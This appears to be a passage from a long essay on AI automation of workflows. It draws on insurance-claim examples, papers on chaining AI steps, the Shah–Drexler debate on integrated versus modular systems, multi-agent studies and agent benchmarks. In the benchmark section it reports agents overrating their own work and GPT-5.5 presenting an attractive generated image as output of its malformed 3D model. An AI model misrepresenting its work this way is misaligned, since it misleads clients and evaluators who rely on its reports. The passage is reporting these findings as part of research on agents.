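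The last row is closer to the kitchen claim, where the settlement letter shows no trace of the coverage mistake. If the check catches only 20% of policy errors, the acceptable cost of an undetected error falls to about $80.

The last row also has the shortest handling time. A check that misses more errors leads to fewer reruns, so an insurer that measured only minutes per claim would think its process had improved. It could find the missed errors by having someone rework a random sample of finished claims from the original documents, but this rework adds to coordination costs.

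People also make mistakes, and if the handler misread as many policies as the AI did, giving her the step would barely improve accuracy. The comparison depends on error rates that a firm has to measure for its own staff and tools, and on whether the final check can detect errors from the early steps.

### Why the order of the steps matters

AI can only chain consecutive steps, so two workflows with the same steps in a different order can benefit from it by different amounts. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with two steps that are hard for AI and two that are easier. A person needs 8 minutes for an easier step. AI succeeds at it 70% of the time and its result takes 6 minutes to check, so using AI for that step alone takes 8.6 minutes on average, longer than a person needs. If hard and easier steps alternate, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two easier steps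 are adjacent, AI can do both with a single check in an average of 12.2 minutes instead of 16, which reduces the total to 24.2.

They summarize this effect in a fragmentation index, which is higher when the steps that suit AI are scattered. When checks take equal time and manual work always takes at least as long as a check, the part of the index that depends on order is

−(q₁q₂ + q₂q₃ + … + qₘ₋₁qₘ)

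Placing reliable steps next to each other raises the sum and lowers the index. The index is a rough guide to the cost of the best plan. Demirer and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, it is between 0.25 and 1.25 times that cost.

Chains also make the gains from better AI uneven. In another of their examples, α measures the quality of the AI, which succeeds at an easy step with probability α and at a hard one with probability α¹¹. When α is below 0.5, the firm uses no AI and the two steps take 14 minutes. As α rises from 0.5 to about 0.92, AI does only the easy step and the time falls to 10.3 minutes. Above 0.92, AI does both steps in a chain, and the time falls to 4 minutes as α approaches 1. The benefit of a small improvement in α jumps almost thirtyfold at the point where the chain becomes worthwhile, so a firm that extrapolated from the early gains would greatly underestimate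 the later ones.

### Passing work from one person to another

The model handles hand-offs between people separately from checks. Over a longer period, a firm can also redraw its jobs, and Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker's hourly pay rises with the total skill the job requires. The cost of one job is

(sum of the skills its tasks require) × (hand-off time + sum of the task times)

The formula describes the trade-off between broad jobs, in which the firm pays for idle skills, and narrow jobs, which need more hand-offs. In an example with three tasks, the skill requirements are 3, 1 and 2, and the tasks take 1, 2 and 2 hours. Handing off the work takes 3 hours after the first task and half an hour after the second.

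| Who does the tasks | Cost if hand-offs are free | Cost with hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Three workers, one task each | 9 | 18.5 |
| One worker does tasks 1 and 2, another does task 3 | 16 | 18 |
| One worker does task 1, another does tasks 2 and 3 | 15 | 24 |
| One worker does everything | 30 | 30 |

Hand-offs double the cost of full specialization and make combining the first two tasks the slightly better option. The best place to divide the work depends on where it is easy to explain to the next worker. A finished design or an approved specification is easy to hand over, but at other points the next worker has to reconstruct everything the last one was thinking. In an insurance claim, for example, a repair estimate is easier to hand over than a handler's half-formed suspicion about an invoice.

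The reason for narrow jobs largely disappears when AI does the work. An insurer that uses a general AI system to read invoices still pays for abilities it isn't using, because a larger system takes more computing power to run, but this usually costs far less than an expert's idle time. Hand-off costs also fall, because in the model they apply only when work passes between people, and AI steps pass results to each other for free.

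### What the data show

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of the model: steps done by AI should tend to be consecutive, a step should be more likely to be done by AI when neighboring steps are, and AI use should be lower where the steps suited to AI are scattered.

Their larger dataset covers about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations from O\*NET, the US government's occupational database. Human annotators had marked the tasks that a language model, alone or with added software, could cut to half the time or less. The researchers identified actual AI use from the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with the AI model Claude to O\*NET tasks. About 13% of the tasks counted as done by AI. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks in order.

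The other dataset contains 13,482 steps from 525 business processes, in the order recorded by people who do the work. It has no information about AI, so the researchers gave each step the labels of the most similar O\*NET task if the match was close enough. Only 15% of the steps had a close enough match. The researchers treated the rest as unsuitable for AI and done by people, so only 4% of all the steps count as done by AI.

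Runs of consecutive AI steps average 1.45 steps in the O\*NET data, longer than in nearly all of the 1,000 versions in which the researchers shuffled each occupation's tasks. In the business processes, the average is 1.16 steps, compared with 1.09 after shuffling. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. With averages this low, most runs in both datasets are a single step.

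To compare similar work in different settings, the researchers used 10,708 O\*NET tasks in 1,748 categories that appear in more than one occupation. They estimated how the probability that AI does a task depends on whether it does the tasks one and two places before and after, controlling for the task's suitability for AI and the number of tasks in the occupation. An AI task immediately before or after raises the probability by 11 percentage points. When the comparison is limited to the same family of occupations or the same category of task, the increase falls to between 4 and 6 points, and tasks two places away have no detectable effect.

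An increase of 4 to 6 points is substantial when the overall rate is about 13%. But in the same comparisons, the increase is only 1 or 2 points, and often statistically indistinguishable from zero, for tasks where people mostly told Claude what to do and took the result. Those tasks are the closest match to automated steps.

The researchers regressed the share of steps done by AI on the share suitable for AI and on a simplified fragmentation index. The index is the number of separate tasks that would remain if every run of suitable steps became one chain, divided by the number of steps. A five-step claim with two adjacent suitable steps would score 4/5. In the business processes, AI use is 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower when the index is one standard deviation higher. In the O\*NET data, the difference is only 0.01 to 0.09 standard deviations, and none of those estimates is distinguishable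 from zero.

In a February 2026 version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues reported a substantial effect across O\*NET occupations, using a narrower measure of which tasks suit AI. In the October version, they no longer find it among occupations. They suggest that the effect appears only in the business processes because those have a recorded order. That is plausible, but the estimate also depends on how close a match they require when transferring labels. It is negative at all eleven thresholds they tried but ranges from −0.63 to −0.11.

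### How far to trust the tests

A language model asked to order a list of tasks might put similar ones next to each other, and AI that can do one task can probably do similar ones. This could produce runs of AI steps that don't exist in real work. To test for this, the researchers had the same model reorder 345 business processes whose documented order they knew. It put 70% of neighboring pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and reproduced the entire sequence 24% of the time. On records of 215,715 real cases, including loan applications and hospital visits, it got 68% of neighboring pairs right. Many of its errors came from misreading labels. In one travel expenses process, it put "Request Payment" first, though it was the second-to-last step.

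The model gets much of the real order right, but it reverses about three in ten pairs of neighboring steps, and all three predictions are about neighbors. The finding about runs also holds in the business processes, where the order did not come from a language model. Those processes contain too few comparable steps to repeat the test on neighbors, so that finding depends entirely on the generated orders.

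The data also don't record checks. If Claude helped with two consecutive tasks, the person may have read the first result carefully before starting the second task. In the model, these would be two augmented steps with two checks, but in the data they would appear as a run of length two.

The criterion for labelling a task as done by AI is also loose. The O\*NET task of conferring with clients when they make a claim on a policy counts as done by AI, although about 45% of the conversations matched to it were people learning about something and Anthropic filtered out the rest. The label can also miss AI use. The researchers counted about a third of the tasks that Anthropic had matched to conversations as manual, because all of those conversations had been filtered out. They also had no data on other AI systems.

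Demirer and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal effects. The evidence that people use AI on adjacent tasks is fairly good. The claim that they do so to avoid checks is the part of the theory that matters most for the cost of joining tools, but it remains untested.

### A chain made of separate tools

The cost formula uses the success rate of each step and the time for the last check, so it applies whether one system does every step or several systems divide the work. An insurer could get the same success rates from three suppliers' tools as easily as from one supplier's. Allianz's system for spoiled-food claims works roughly like this.

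The formula assumes that each tool can use the previous tool's output before anyone has looked at it. Suppose the policy checker, estimator and drafting tool come from different suppliers, and each of the two connections between them works 95% of the time. The expected time rises from 13.0 to 14.4 minutes. If a person checked the result after every step instead, it would be 32.7 minutes. In this example, human checks account for nearly all the time spent on coordination. Beyond removing those checks, using a single system with perfect hand-offs would save only another 1.4 minutes.

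The insurer therefore has a strong reason to remove people from between the steps, as Branwen argued, but a much weaker reason to replace the tools with a single system. The case for a single system is stronger if the final check doesn't catch lost information. For example, the category "burst pipe" passed correctly from one tool to the next but left out the fact that mattered. Losses like this lead to wrong payments instead of reruns, and they can cost far more than paying a handler for 1.4 minutes.

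An insurer can reduce these costs without merging its tools. Suppose it adds a tool that compares the invoice with the policy decision, catches half of the policy errors and reruns the policy check before a person sees the result. The policy check's success rate would rise from 0.95 to about 0.974, and the handler would spend no extra time. Experiments on teams of AI agents better show how well such checks work in practice.

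The model is least informative about unusual claims, because it takes the steps and their order as given. For example, phoning the plumber before estimating the damage adds a step and reorders the others, but the dynamic program can't choose a step that isn't on its list.

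## Does a system trained as a whole beat one composed of parts?

The chain calculations take each step's success rate as given, but how the tools are joined may affect those rates. If the parts of a claims system were trained together, the system might learn to pass on the plumber's remark because doing so had led to correct payments, even if no engineer had made a field for it. Shah and Drexler argued by email about whether systems trained this way would eventually replace sets of separate services.

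### Shah's claim and Drexler's answer

End-to-end training means training one system on the final result, without fixing by hand what its parts do. To translate speech, for example, developers can train a recognizer on correct transcripts to turn recordings into text, and separately train a translator on correct translations to turn that text into another language. With end-to-end training, they adjust the whole system at once to bring its output closer to the correct translation. The system doesn't have to produce a transcript.

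Shah claimed that an opaque, well-integrated system will outperform a transparent, modular one on any particular task, given enough computing power, data and model size. He meant only performance on the task itself, and agreed that the modular system would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

A large enough network could learn to do exactly what the recognizer and translator do together, so its best possible performance is at least as good as theirs. The disagreement is about how much data and computing power are needed, and whether developers will have them.

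Shah relied mostly on the record of end-to-end training in computer vision, language processing and robotics, but he also thought human abilities supported the same conclusion. Our intuitive sense of other people is far better than any theory psychologists have written down, and academics who know two fields sometimes solve a problem in one with a way of thinking from the other. Shah suspected that people divide large jobs into parts because their brains and experience are limited.

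Drexler replied in his report that a general system has no single task to train on. He imagined a system that could both drive a car and hold a witty conversation, and asked what inputs, outputs and measure of success would train it well for both, since each skill relates inputs to results in its own way. He thought it more promising to give the system separate resources, such as knowledge of how vehicles handle and knowledge of travel and philosophy, and train it to use them.

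He also argued that direct links between distant skills are sparse. Knowing celestial mechanics, for example, does little to help someone read ancient Greek. A system with 100 skills has 4,950 possible pairs, but if each skill needed direct links to only five others, developers would have to build just 250 links. Shah thought the sparseness reflected human limitations, but said he didn't know how to argue the point further. A commenter suggested training one network to play Mario and another to translate Greek, connecting their inner layers, and seeing whether further training strengthens the connections. Sparse links can still be important, as in the kitchen claim, which went wrong because one was missing.

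Drexler's third answer was that separate services can share what they learn. They can exchange vectors instead of words, and developers can jointly train services that often work together. He described a Google translation network that handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, no more than a network for a single pair. It did nearly as well as the best single-pair networks. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal vectors, whatever their language.

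That example supports Ngo's case for merging services that need the same abilities at least as much as it supports Drexler, because twelve separate translation networks would each have had to learn many of the same things. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo adds that learned representations were already outperforming the ones people designed.

Joint training is a middle case between the two positions. Suppose a spelling corrector, a text classifier and a translator keep their separate jobs but share one language model, and each sends its errors back to improve that model. Shah broadly accepted that such mixtures were possible, but he worried that the services would become harder to understand as they adapted to one another, and that nobody could be sure what information each one lacked. If Drexler's services keep up with integrated systems by training together, they may lose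 much of the transparency that made them attractive.

Shah kept the question of goals separate. He thought it reasonable to expect that even opaque, well-integrated systems would be specialized for bounded tasks and wouldn't search broadly for long-term plans.

### What a transcript leaves out

Researchers have built speech translation systems both ways for years. In the composed version, called a cascade, a speech recognizer produces a transcript and a translator works from it. The weak point is the transcript, which leaves out tone of voice and emphasis, so a sarcastic "great" looks the same as a sincere one. If the recognizer gets a word wrong, the translator has no recording to check.

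The newest integrated systems, called SpeechLLMs, use an adapter to turn an audio encoder's output into vectors that a large language model can use. The encoder and the language model often start as separate products, so a SpeechLLM is itself a set of parts trained to work together.

*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 cascades, 6 SpeechLLMs and 4 older direct systems on 16 test collections covering 13 language pairs. The cascades were the most reliable overall, but the two best SpeechLLMs, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, often matched or beat them. Native speakers also scored one leading system of each kind out of 100, giving the cascade an average of 81.7, the SpeechLLM 80.4 and the direct system 78.3. The cascade beat the SpeechLLM in five of eight translation directions, with only 60 items in each, so the two were about level.

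Relying on a transcript hurt performance in some of the expected cases. In noisy recordings, speech recognizers often produced words that nobody had said, and the language models, which had no access to the audio, passed the errors on or made them worse. All but one of the SpeechLLMs handled noise at least as well as the other systems. The kitchen claim failed in a similar way because the policy checker received "burst pipe" and had no invoice to compare it with.

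Emotional speech gave the opposite result. The cascades were more robust than every SpeechLLM except Qwen3-Omni, even though tone matters most there. Access to the voice helps only if a system has learned to use it, and most of the SpeechLLMs apparently hadn't done so well enough to offset their other weaknesses.

These results are hard to interpret because the systems contain different language models. Papi and colleagues therefore compared Qwen3-Omni with four cascades that combine its underlying language model, Qwen3, with different recognizers. The scores below come from xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality on which 100 is best.

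| Test recordings | Qwen3-Omni (integrated) | Best cascade | Worst cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read sentences, from English | 94.4 | 93.1 | 91.3 |
| Read sentences, into English | 93.5 | 92.1 | 89.4 |
| Volunteers' recordings, from English | 87.7 | 88.3 | 83.9 |
| Volunteers' recordings, into English | 85.2 | 84.8 | 81.3 |
| European Parliament, from English | 91.8 | 91.7 | 89.6 |
| European Parliament, into English | 87.4 | 87.9 | 83.6 |
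| Online videos, from English | 66.3 | 65.0 | 35.8 |

The integrated model beats the best cascade in five of the seven rows, but never by more than 1.4 points. These gaps are small, since people agree with the measure's ranking about 90% of the time when two systems differ by 2 points. This is the fairest of the comparisons, and it mildly favors Shah.

The "best cascade" column favors the cascades, because no single recognizer is best in every row. To match it, a developer would need to know in advance which recognizer suits each kind of recording. The cascade that uses the Whisper recognizer throughout scores lower than the integrated model in all seven rows, by up to 3.6 points. A poor choice of recognizer can lower the score much more. On the online videos, which often have background noise, the same language model scores 65.0 with Whisper and 35.8 with a recognizer called Seamless.

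Neither design was clearly faster. The two least efficient systems that Papi and colleagues timed, a cascade and a SpeechLLM, were also the two that translated best.

When the output is also speech, the choice depends even more on what the customer wants. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,248 combinations of system and language. The architectures were within a few points of each other on translation quality but differed by more than 30% in how natural the speech sounded and how well it preserved the speaker's voice, and none was best at everything.

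### More data for the parts than for the whole

In *Revisiting Direct Speech-to-Text Translation with Speech LLMs*, Pareras, Gállego and colleagues (2025) tested how much data end-to-end training needs to win. They trained two versions of the same language model, one that wrote a transcript before translating and one that translated immediately. They began with about 55,000 hours of speech with transcripts but only about 2,200 hours with translations. The version that transcribed first scored about 5 points higher on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a reference.

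To get more data for the direct version, the researchers had a language model translate existing transcripts. This produced about 30,000 hours of translated speech, counting each recording once for every language they translated it into. They trained new models on increasing amounts of this data, in steps of one fifth. The direct version kept improving as the data grew, while the other version peaked at one fifth and then declined. With all the data, the direct version was still behind that peak, though it nearly caught up when translating from Catalan. It needed only about half as much computation.

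The trend supports Shah, but less strongly than it appears to. The version that transcribed first declined as its transcripts got worse, and the researchers suspect this was partly because each recording was repeated for several languages. A better training recipe might have avoided the decline. The new translations were also made from written transcripts, so the direct version couldn't learn from them how to use a speaker's tone, which is supposed to be one of its main advantages.

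An insurer would face a similar shortage. It may have millions of invoices with totals it can verify, enough to train a form reader. It has far fewer claims that somebody has fully investigated to establish the right payment. It could train a system on the payments it actually made, but those include mistakes like the kitchen claim, and the system would learn to repeat them. End-to-end training works best where the final result is easy to check, so it suits insurance claims poorly.

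*MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) reports that cascades performed best in the 2025 International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) contest for translating while the speaker is still talking. The MLLP-VRAIN team entered another cascade in 2026 and also hoped to learn from it which components to build into a SpeechLLM later.

*KIT’s Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025* (2025) describes how a team from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology used both designs. For the translation contest, the team built a cascade, partly because more training data was available for the parts. For another contest, in which one system had to follow many instructions about speech, the team chose a SpeechLLM because training a separate cascade for each task would have been inefficient.

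Shah expected integrated systems to win on any particular task, but the Karlsruhe team used components for the particular task. Drexler expected the need for many abilities to favor separate components, but the team used an integrated model for the wide range of tasks. Its choice fits Ngo's argument better, since all the tasks in the second contest required understanding speech. One team's choice is only an example, but the same reasoning would apply to an insurer that wants to read invoices, policies, letters and medical reports.

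### Perception, prediction and planning in a car

A modular driving system has three main parts. Perception turns camera images and other sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will go, and planning chooses the car's path. Suppose a man at the curb is looking at his phone and leaning toward the road. If perception outputs only "pedestrian, standing still, one meter from the curb", planning receives nothing that would make it slow the car. An end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into steering and braking commands, so it can learn to react to the lean without a category for it.

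End-to-end training also has a weakness. Drexler points out that children chasing balls are rare on roads but common on playgrounds. A network trained only on driving may get too few examples of them. A separate model of human behavior could learn about them on playgrounds and supply that knowledge to the car. This example supports Shah's concession that modular systems may generalize better.

Developers can also train the three parts together, adjusting all of them to improve the final path. Perception still produces a list of objects that engineers can inspect, but it also passes on vectors that carry details the list omits. An insurer could do something similar by giving its policy checker both the category "burst pipe" and the invoice.

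Comparing the two designs fairly is much harder in driving than in translation. Researchers can test two translation systems on the same recording, but a car's actions change what its sensors detect next, so a recording of one car's trip is a poor test of how another would drive. Serious crashes are also rare, and companies with different designs use different sensors and maps on different roads, so comparing their safety records can't isolate the effect of end-to-end training.

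### One agent or a team of agents

Many composed systems now consist of several AI agents that send each other messages. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared such teams with single agents, which can use tools but do all their reasoning in one continuous sequence. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements:

- a single agent;
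- independent agents, whose answers a program puts together without comparing them;
- a centralized team, in which one agent assigns work to the others and checks it;
- a decentralized team, in which the agents discuss the task in rounds;
- a hybrid, with a coordinating agent and some direct discussion.

Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions, and each team had the same total turn limit as a single agent. One model was no longer available for two of the six sets of tasks, which left 260 combinations.

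| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative to single agent | Worst team, relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

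Averaged over all tasks and teams, the effect was close to zero (−0.3%), but that average hides very large differences between tasks.

The financial tasks divide naturally into parts that agents can work on in parallel. One agent can read the news about a merger while a second reads company filings and a third considers the effect on operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent did these parts in sequence and explored each less thoroughly. The success rate rose from 35% with a single agent to 63% with a centralized team.

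Crafting an object in Minecraft is sequential. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team had one agent find the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, since the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up its limited turns on messages, and success fell from 57% with the single agent to 28% with the team.

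A household insurance claim is mostly sequential, because what the insurer learns from one document affects what it should do with the next. A claim for a factory fire is more like the financial tasks, because separate agents could value the building, the stock and the lost income at the same time, and each valuation would depend only slightly on the others.

Teams also cost more to run. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, as a single agent with the same performance. A centralized team used 3.85 times as many. If a single agent's computation cost 50 cents per claim, a centralized team's would cost about $1.93, still much less than the $6.67 for ten minutes of a handler's time at $40 an hour. An insurer would pay the difference if the team got more claims right, so for expensive decisions the effect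 on accuracy matters far more than the cost of tokens.

### How far the experiments generalize

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If that were generally true, teams would become less useful for any given task as models improved. But the exact threshold is very uncertain because it is a ratio of two estimated effects, and one of them, the direct effect of adding agents, isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The results also include exceptions on both sides of the threshold. The best team slightly improved office work, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and barely improved command-line work, where a single agent succeeded 34% of the time.

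The estimate that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a centralized team, measures the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. The researchers infer this extra work from logs. By their other measure, teams failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Checking by a coordinator probably still helps.

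The statistical model based on these results explains a little over a third of the variation in performance on held-out data, but it identifies the best arrangement for 87% of held-out combinations. It is therefore more useful for choosing a design than for predicting how well the design will work. The equal limit on turns also matters, because an insurer that cared more about accuracy than cost could give each team member as many turns as a single agent, which might reduce the losses on sequential work.

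*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a study by Cemri and colleagues (2025) of why teams of agents fail. They examined seven popular frameworks for building such teams on more than 200 tasks, and the teams often did little better than a single agent. In one breakdown, about 42% of failures came from the system's design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop, and 37% from problems between agents, such as lost context or conflicting assumptions. Most of the rest came from poor checking or from stopping too early.

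The second group includes the error in the kitchen claim. Cemri and colleagues found that rewriting the instructions wasn't enough to fix these failures, and that the teams needed deeper organizational changes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that better models alone won't remove every kind of failure, since even groups of capable people fail when they are badly organized. Better models can still reduce the problem by making a single agent good enough that nobody needs a team.

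Later work has somewhat strengthened the case for single agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a finding by Xu and colleagues (2026) that single agents with the same tools and the same retrieved information often match or beat teams at much lower cost. Equal information is important to that comparison because, if a team does better only when it has more documents, an insurer can give the same documents to one agent.

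*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that earlier rules for when to use teams of agents came from tests with no user involved. It examines the same question in a preregistered study of agents that serve users, and concludes that "the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design." Insurance claims also involve a user, since the customer can answer questions and send more photographs, and her answers may change what every agent on a team should do.

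### Copies of one model

In the main comparison by Kim and colleagues, each team used a single model in several roles. Because its members had the same knowledge and abilities, the gains in financial analysis came from dividing the reading and combining the results, not from specialist skills. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about Drexler's 2025 proposal for thousands of small specialist models. It is a better test of his role architectures, and it suggests that separate roles help when the work divides cleanly and hurt when each decision depends on the previous one.

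The single agents weren't pure examples of Shah's integrated system either, because they called tools for searching, editing files and running programs, up to 16 of them in the office tasks. But each agent kept everything it had read, tried and concluded in one context. For sequential work, the best current arrangement often seems to be one general model that holds the context and calls narrow tools for results that are easy to specify. In the kitchen claim, that model would read the invoice and the policy itself and use a tool to look up the price of flooring.

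The merging of abilities that Ngo expected happened when the model was trained, and a firm can still assemble its workflow from parts. An insurer that gives a general model instructions and tools hasn't trained anything on whole claims. It has bought a model with integrated skills and combined those skills into a process, so evidence that integrated models are better at each skill doesn't show that the process needs end-to-end training.

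For Drexler, using one model in many roles makes services easier to join but removes an old reason for keeping them apart, since a reader and a policy checker no longer need different abilities. How much information is lost between them now depends mainly on what the designer chooses to pass on. If the designer passes on everything, each role has to read the whole file, and the insurer pays for each reading. If every role needs the whole file, a single agent would usually be simpler. Separate roles are still worthwhile where they can work in parallel, or where the insurer wants a check by a copy of the model that hasn't seen the first copy's reasoning.

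Developers could also train the copies together on the final result. The reader might then learn to pass on details that change a coverage decision, such as the plumber's remark, without a person having to anticipate them. But the copies might also develop a shorthand that means little to anyone else, as Shah warned. If a customer disputed a refusal, the insurer might then be unable to explain it, even with a complete record of the messages between its services.

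## Can AI carry whole projects, or only single tasks?

The case for agents assumes that AI does the steps of a job much better than the whole job. How much that gap supports the case depends on why whole jobs fail. If an insurer wrongly pays the flooded kitchen claim because no tool connected the plumber's remark with the policy, better planning would help. But if the system misread the plumber's handwriting, an agent using the same reader would fail too, and the insurer needs a better reader.

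### Documents, paid projects and office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI on single tasks. The tasks come from professionals who average 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Each task calls for one finished product.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on complete freelance projects that clients paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver everything the client ordered. The index has 240 projects, representing over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000 (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI.

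Two other tests involve moving between office applications. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, a set of 480 tasks that investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote for the company Mercor. Agents work in simulated workplaces full of files, on tasks such as reviewing a contract or valuing a company in a spreadsheet. The second, *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), simulates a small software firm where an agent has to browse internal websites, write and run code, and message coworkers simulated by language models.

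| Test | How the work is judged | Best agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts compare it with a professional's version | Approaching expert quality in October 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index | Three people decide by majority whether it is at least as good as a professional's version | 2.5% of projects in October 2025, 15.8% in July 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | It has to meet every criterion on a list | 24.0% of tasks in January 2026 |
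| TheAgentCompany | A program checks several milestones and gives partial credit | 30% of tasks |

The last two results come from models that are now well behind the best, so they say little about what agents can do today.

In October 2025, models were close to experts on single products but succeeded at almost none of the paid projects. The difficulty of joining steps together may not explain the whole difference, because the tests also differ in other ways. Many of the freelance projects require 3D models, video or sound, and agents are still bad at operating the graphical programs that professionals use for these. An agent that can't model a ring will fail a jewelry project even if it plans well.

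Scoring rules also affect the results. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) explains that *APEX-Agents* requires an agent to meet every criterion. Small weaknesses therefore multiply, as in O-ring production. An agent that met each of four criteria 70% of the time, independently, would pass only 24% of tasks. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on a new model, treats GDPval as a measure of the finished product and APEX-Agents as a measure of sustained work across files and applications. That describes the tasks fairly, but a low score under an all-or-nothing rule doesn't necessarily mean that the agent failed to sustain its work.

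### What raised the freelance score

The rise in the best rate to 15.8% is the best evidence that agents are getting better at whole projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports this rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which works out to 38 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The Decoder reported 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects that evaluators had scored before the US government restricted access to the model. Developers have released stronger models since, so the best rate is probably higher now.

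Some of the improvement may come from the setup. Each agent had a full desktop computer with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticize its work. The center found that the working agents tended to overrate their own work. The critic opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent them back until they passed or the budget ran out. The best scores on whole projects therefore came from combining two agents, though both were general rather than narrow.

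Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. If every project used the full budget, each acceptable result would cost about $950 in computation, compared with an average price of roughly $580 for the professionals' work. Any projects that finished under budget would lower that cost, but someone also has to go through the results to find the 16% that are acceptable.

That checking is hard to automate. The center built an AI judge and calibrated it so that it matched human evaluators on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was supposed to come from its 3D model, which was malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model.

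### Measuring ability by the length of the task

The research organization METR gives AI agents tasks of very different lengths and measures how their success rate changes with length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Length here means the time a skilled human would need, not the time the AI takes, which is usually much less.

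METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experts to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. Agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

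The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR doesn't count many short jobs as one long task, so a thousand separate one-hour math problems would still be a one-hour task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals another problem. A long horizon is therefore fairly direct evidence that an agent can order its own steps and change its plans, at least in software.

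By that measure, progress has been very fast. In early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The estimate was imprecise because METR had too few long tasks, and it added longer ones in November. According to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon of leading models is doubling every 3.6 months. For most tasks in the new set, the time a person needs was estimated rather than measured.

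The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the human time by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that nearly all tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

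### A constant chance of failure

A 50% success rate is far too low for most insurers, so they need to know how much shorter a task has to be for an agent to do it reliably. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, because a longer task contains more steps and any of them can end the attempt. Success then falls exponentially, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

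probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

An agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h, where h is its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 10-hour horizon therefore reaches 80% only on tasks of about 3.2 hours, and 99% only on tasks of about 9 minutes. If this is right, a firm that needs high reliability should divide long jobs into short pieces and check each one, which would bring back many of the coordination costs that the agent was supposed to remove.

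Ord's formula came fairly close to the early data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), METR's first paper on the subject, found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas the formula predicts a factor of 3.1. The fit is much worse for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was a little over an hour in METR's standard analysis, compared with the 3.9 hours the formula predicts.

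Part of the discrepancy comes from METR's curve. Opus 4.6 failed a few very short tasks, and those failures flatten the whole curve. When METR (2026) counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon nearly doubled and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

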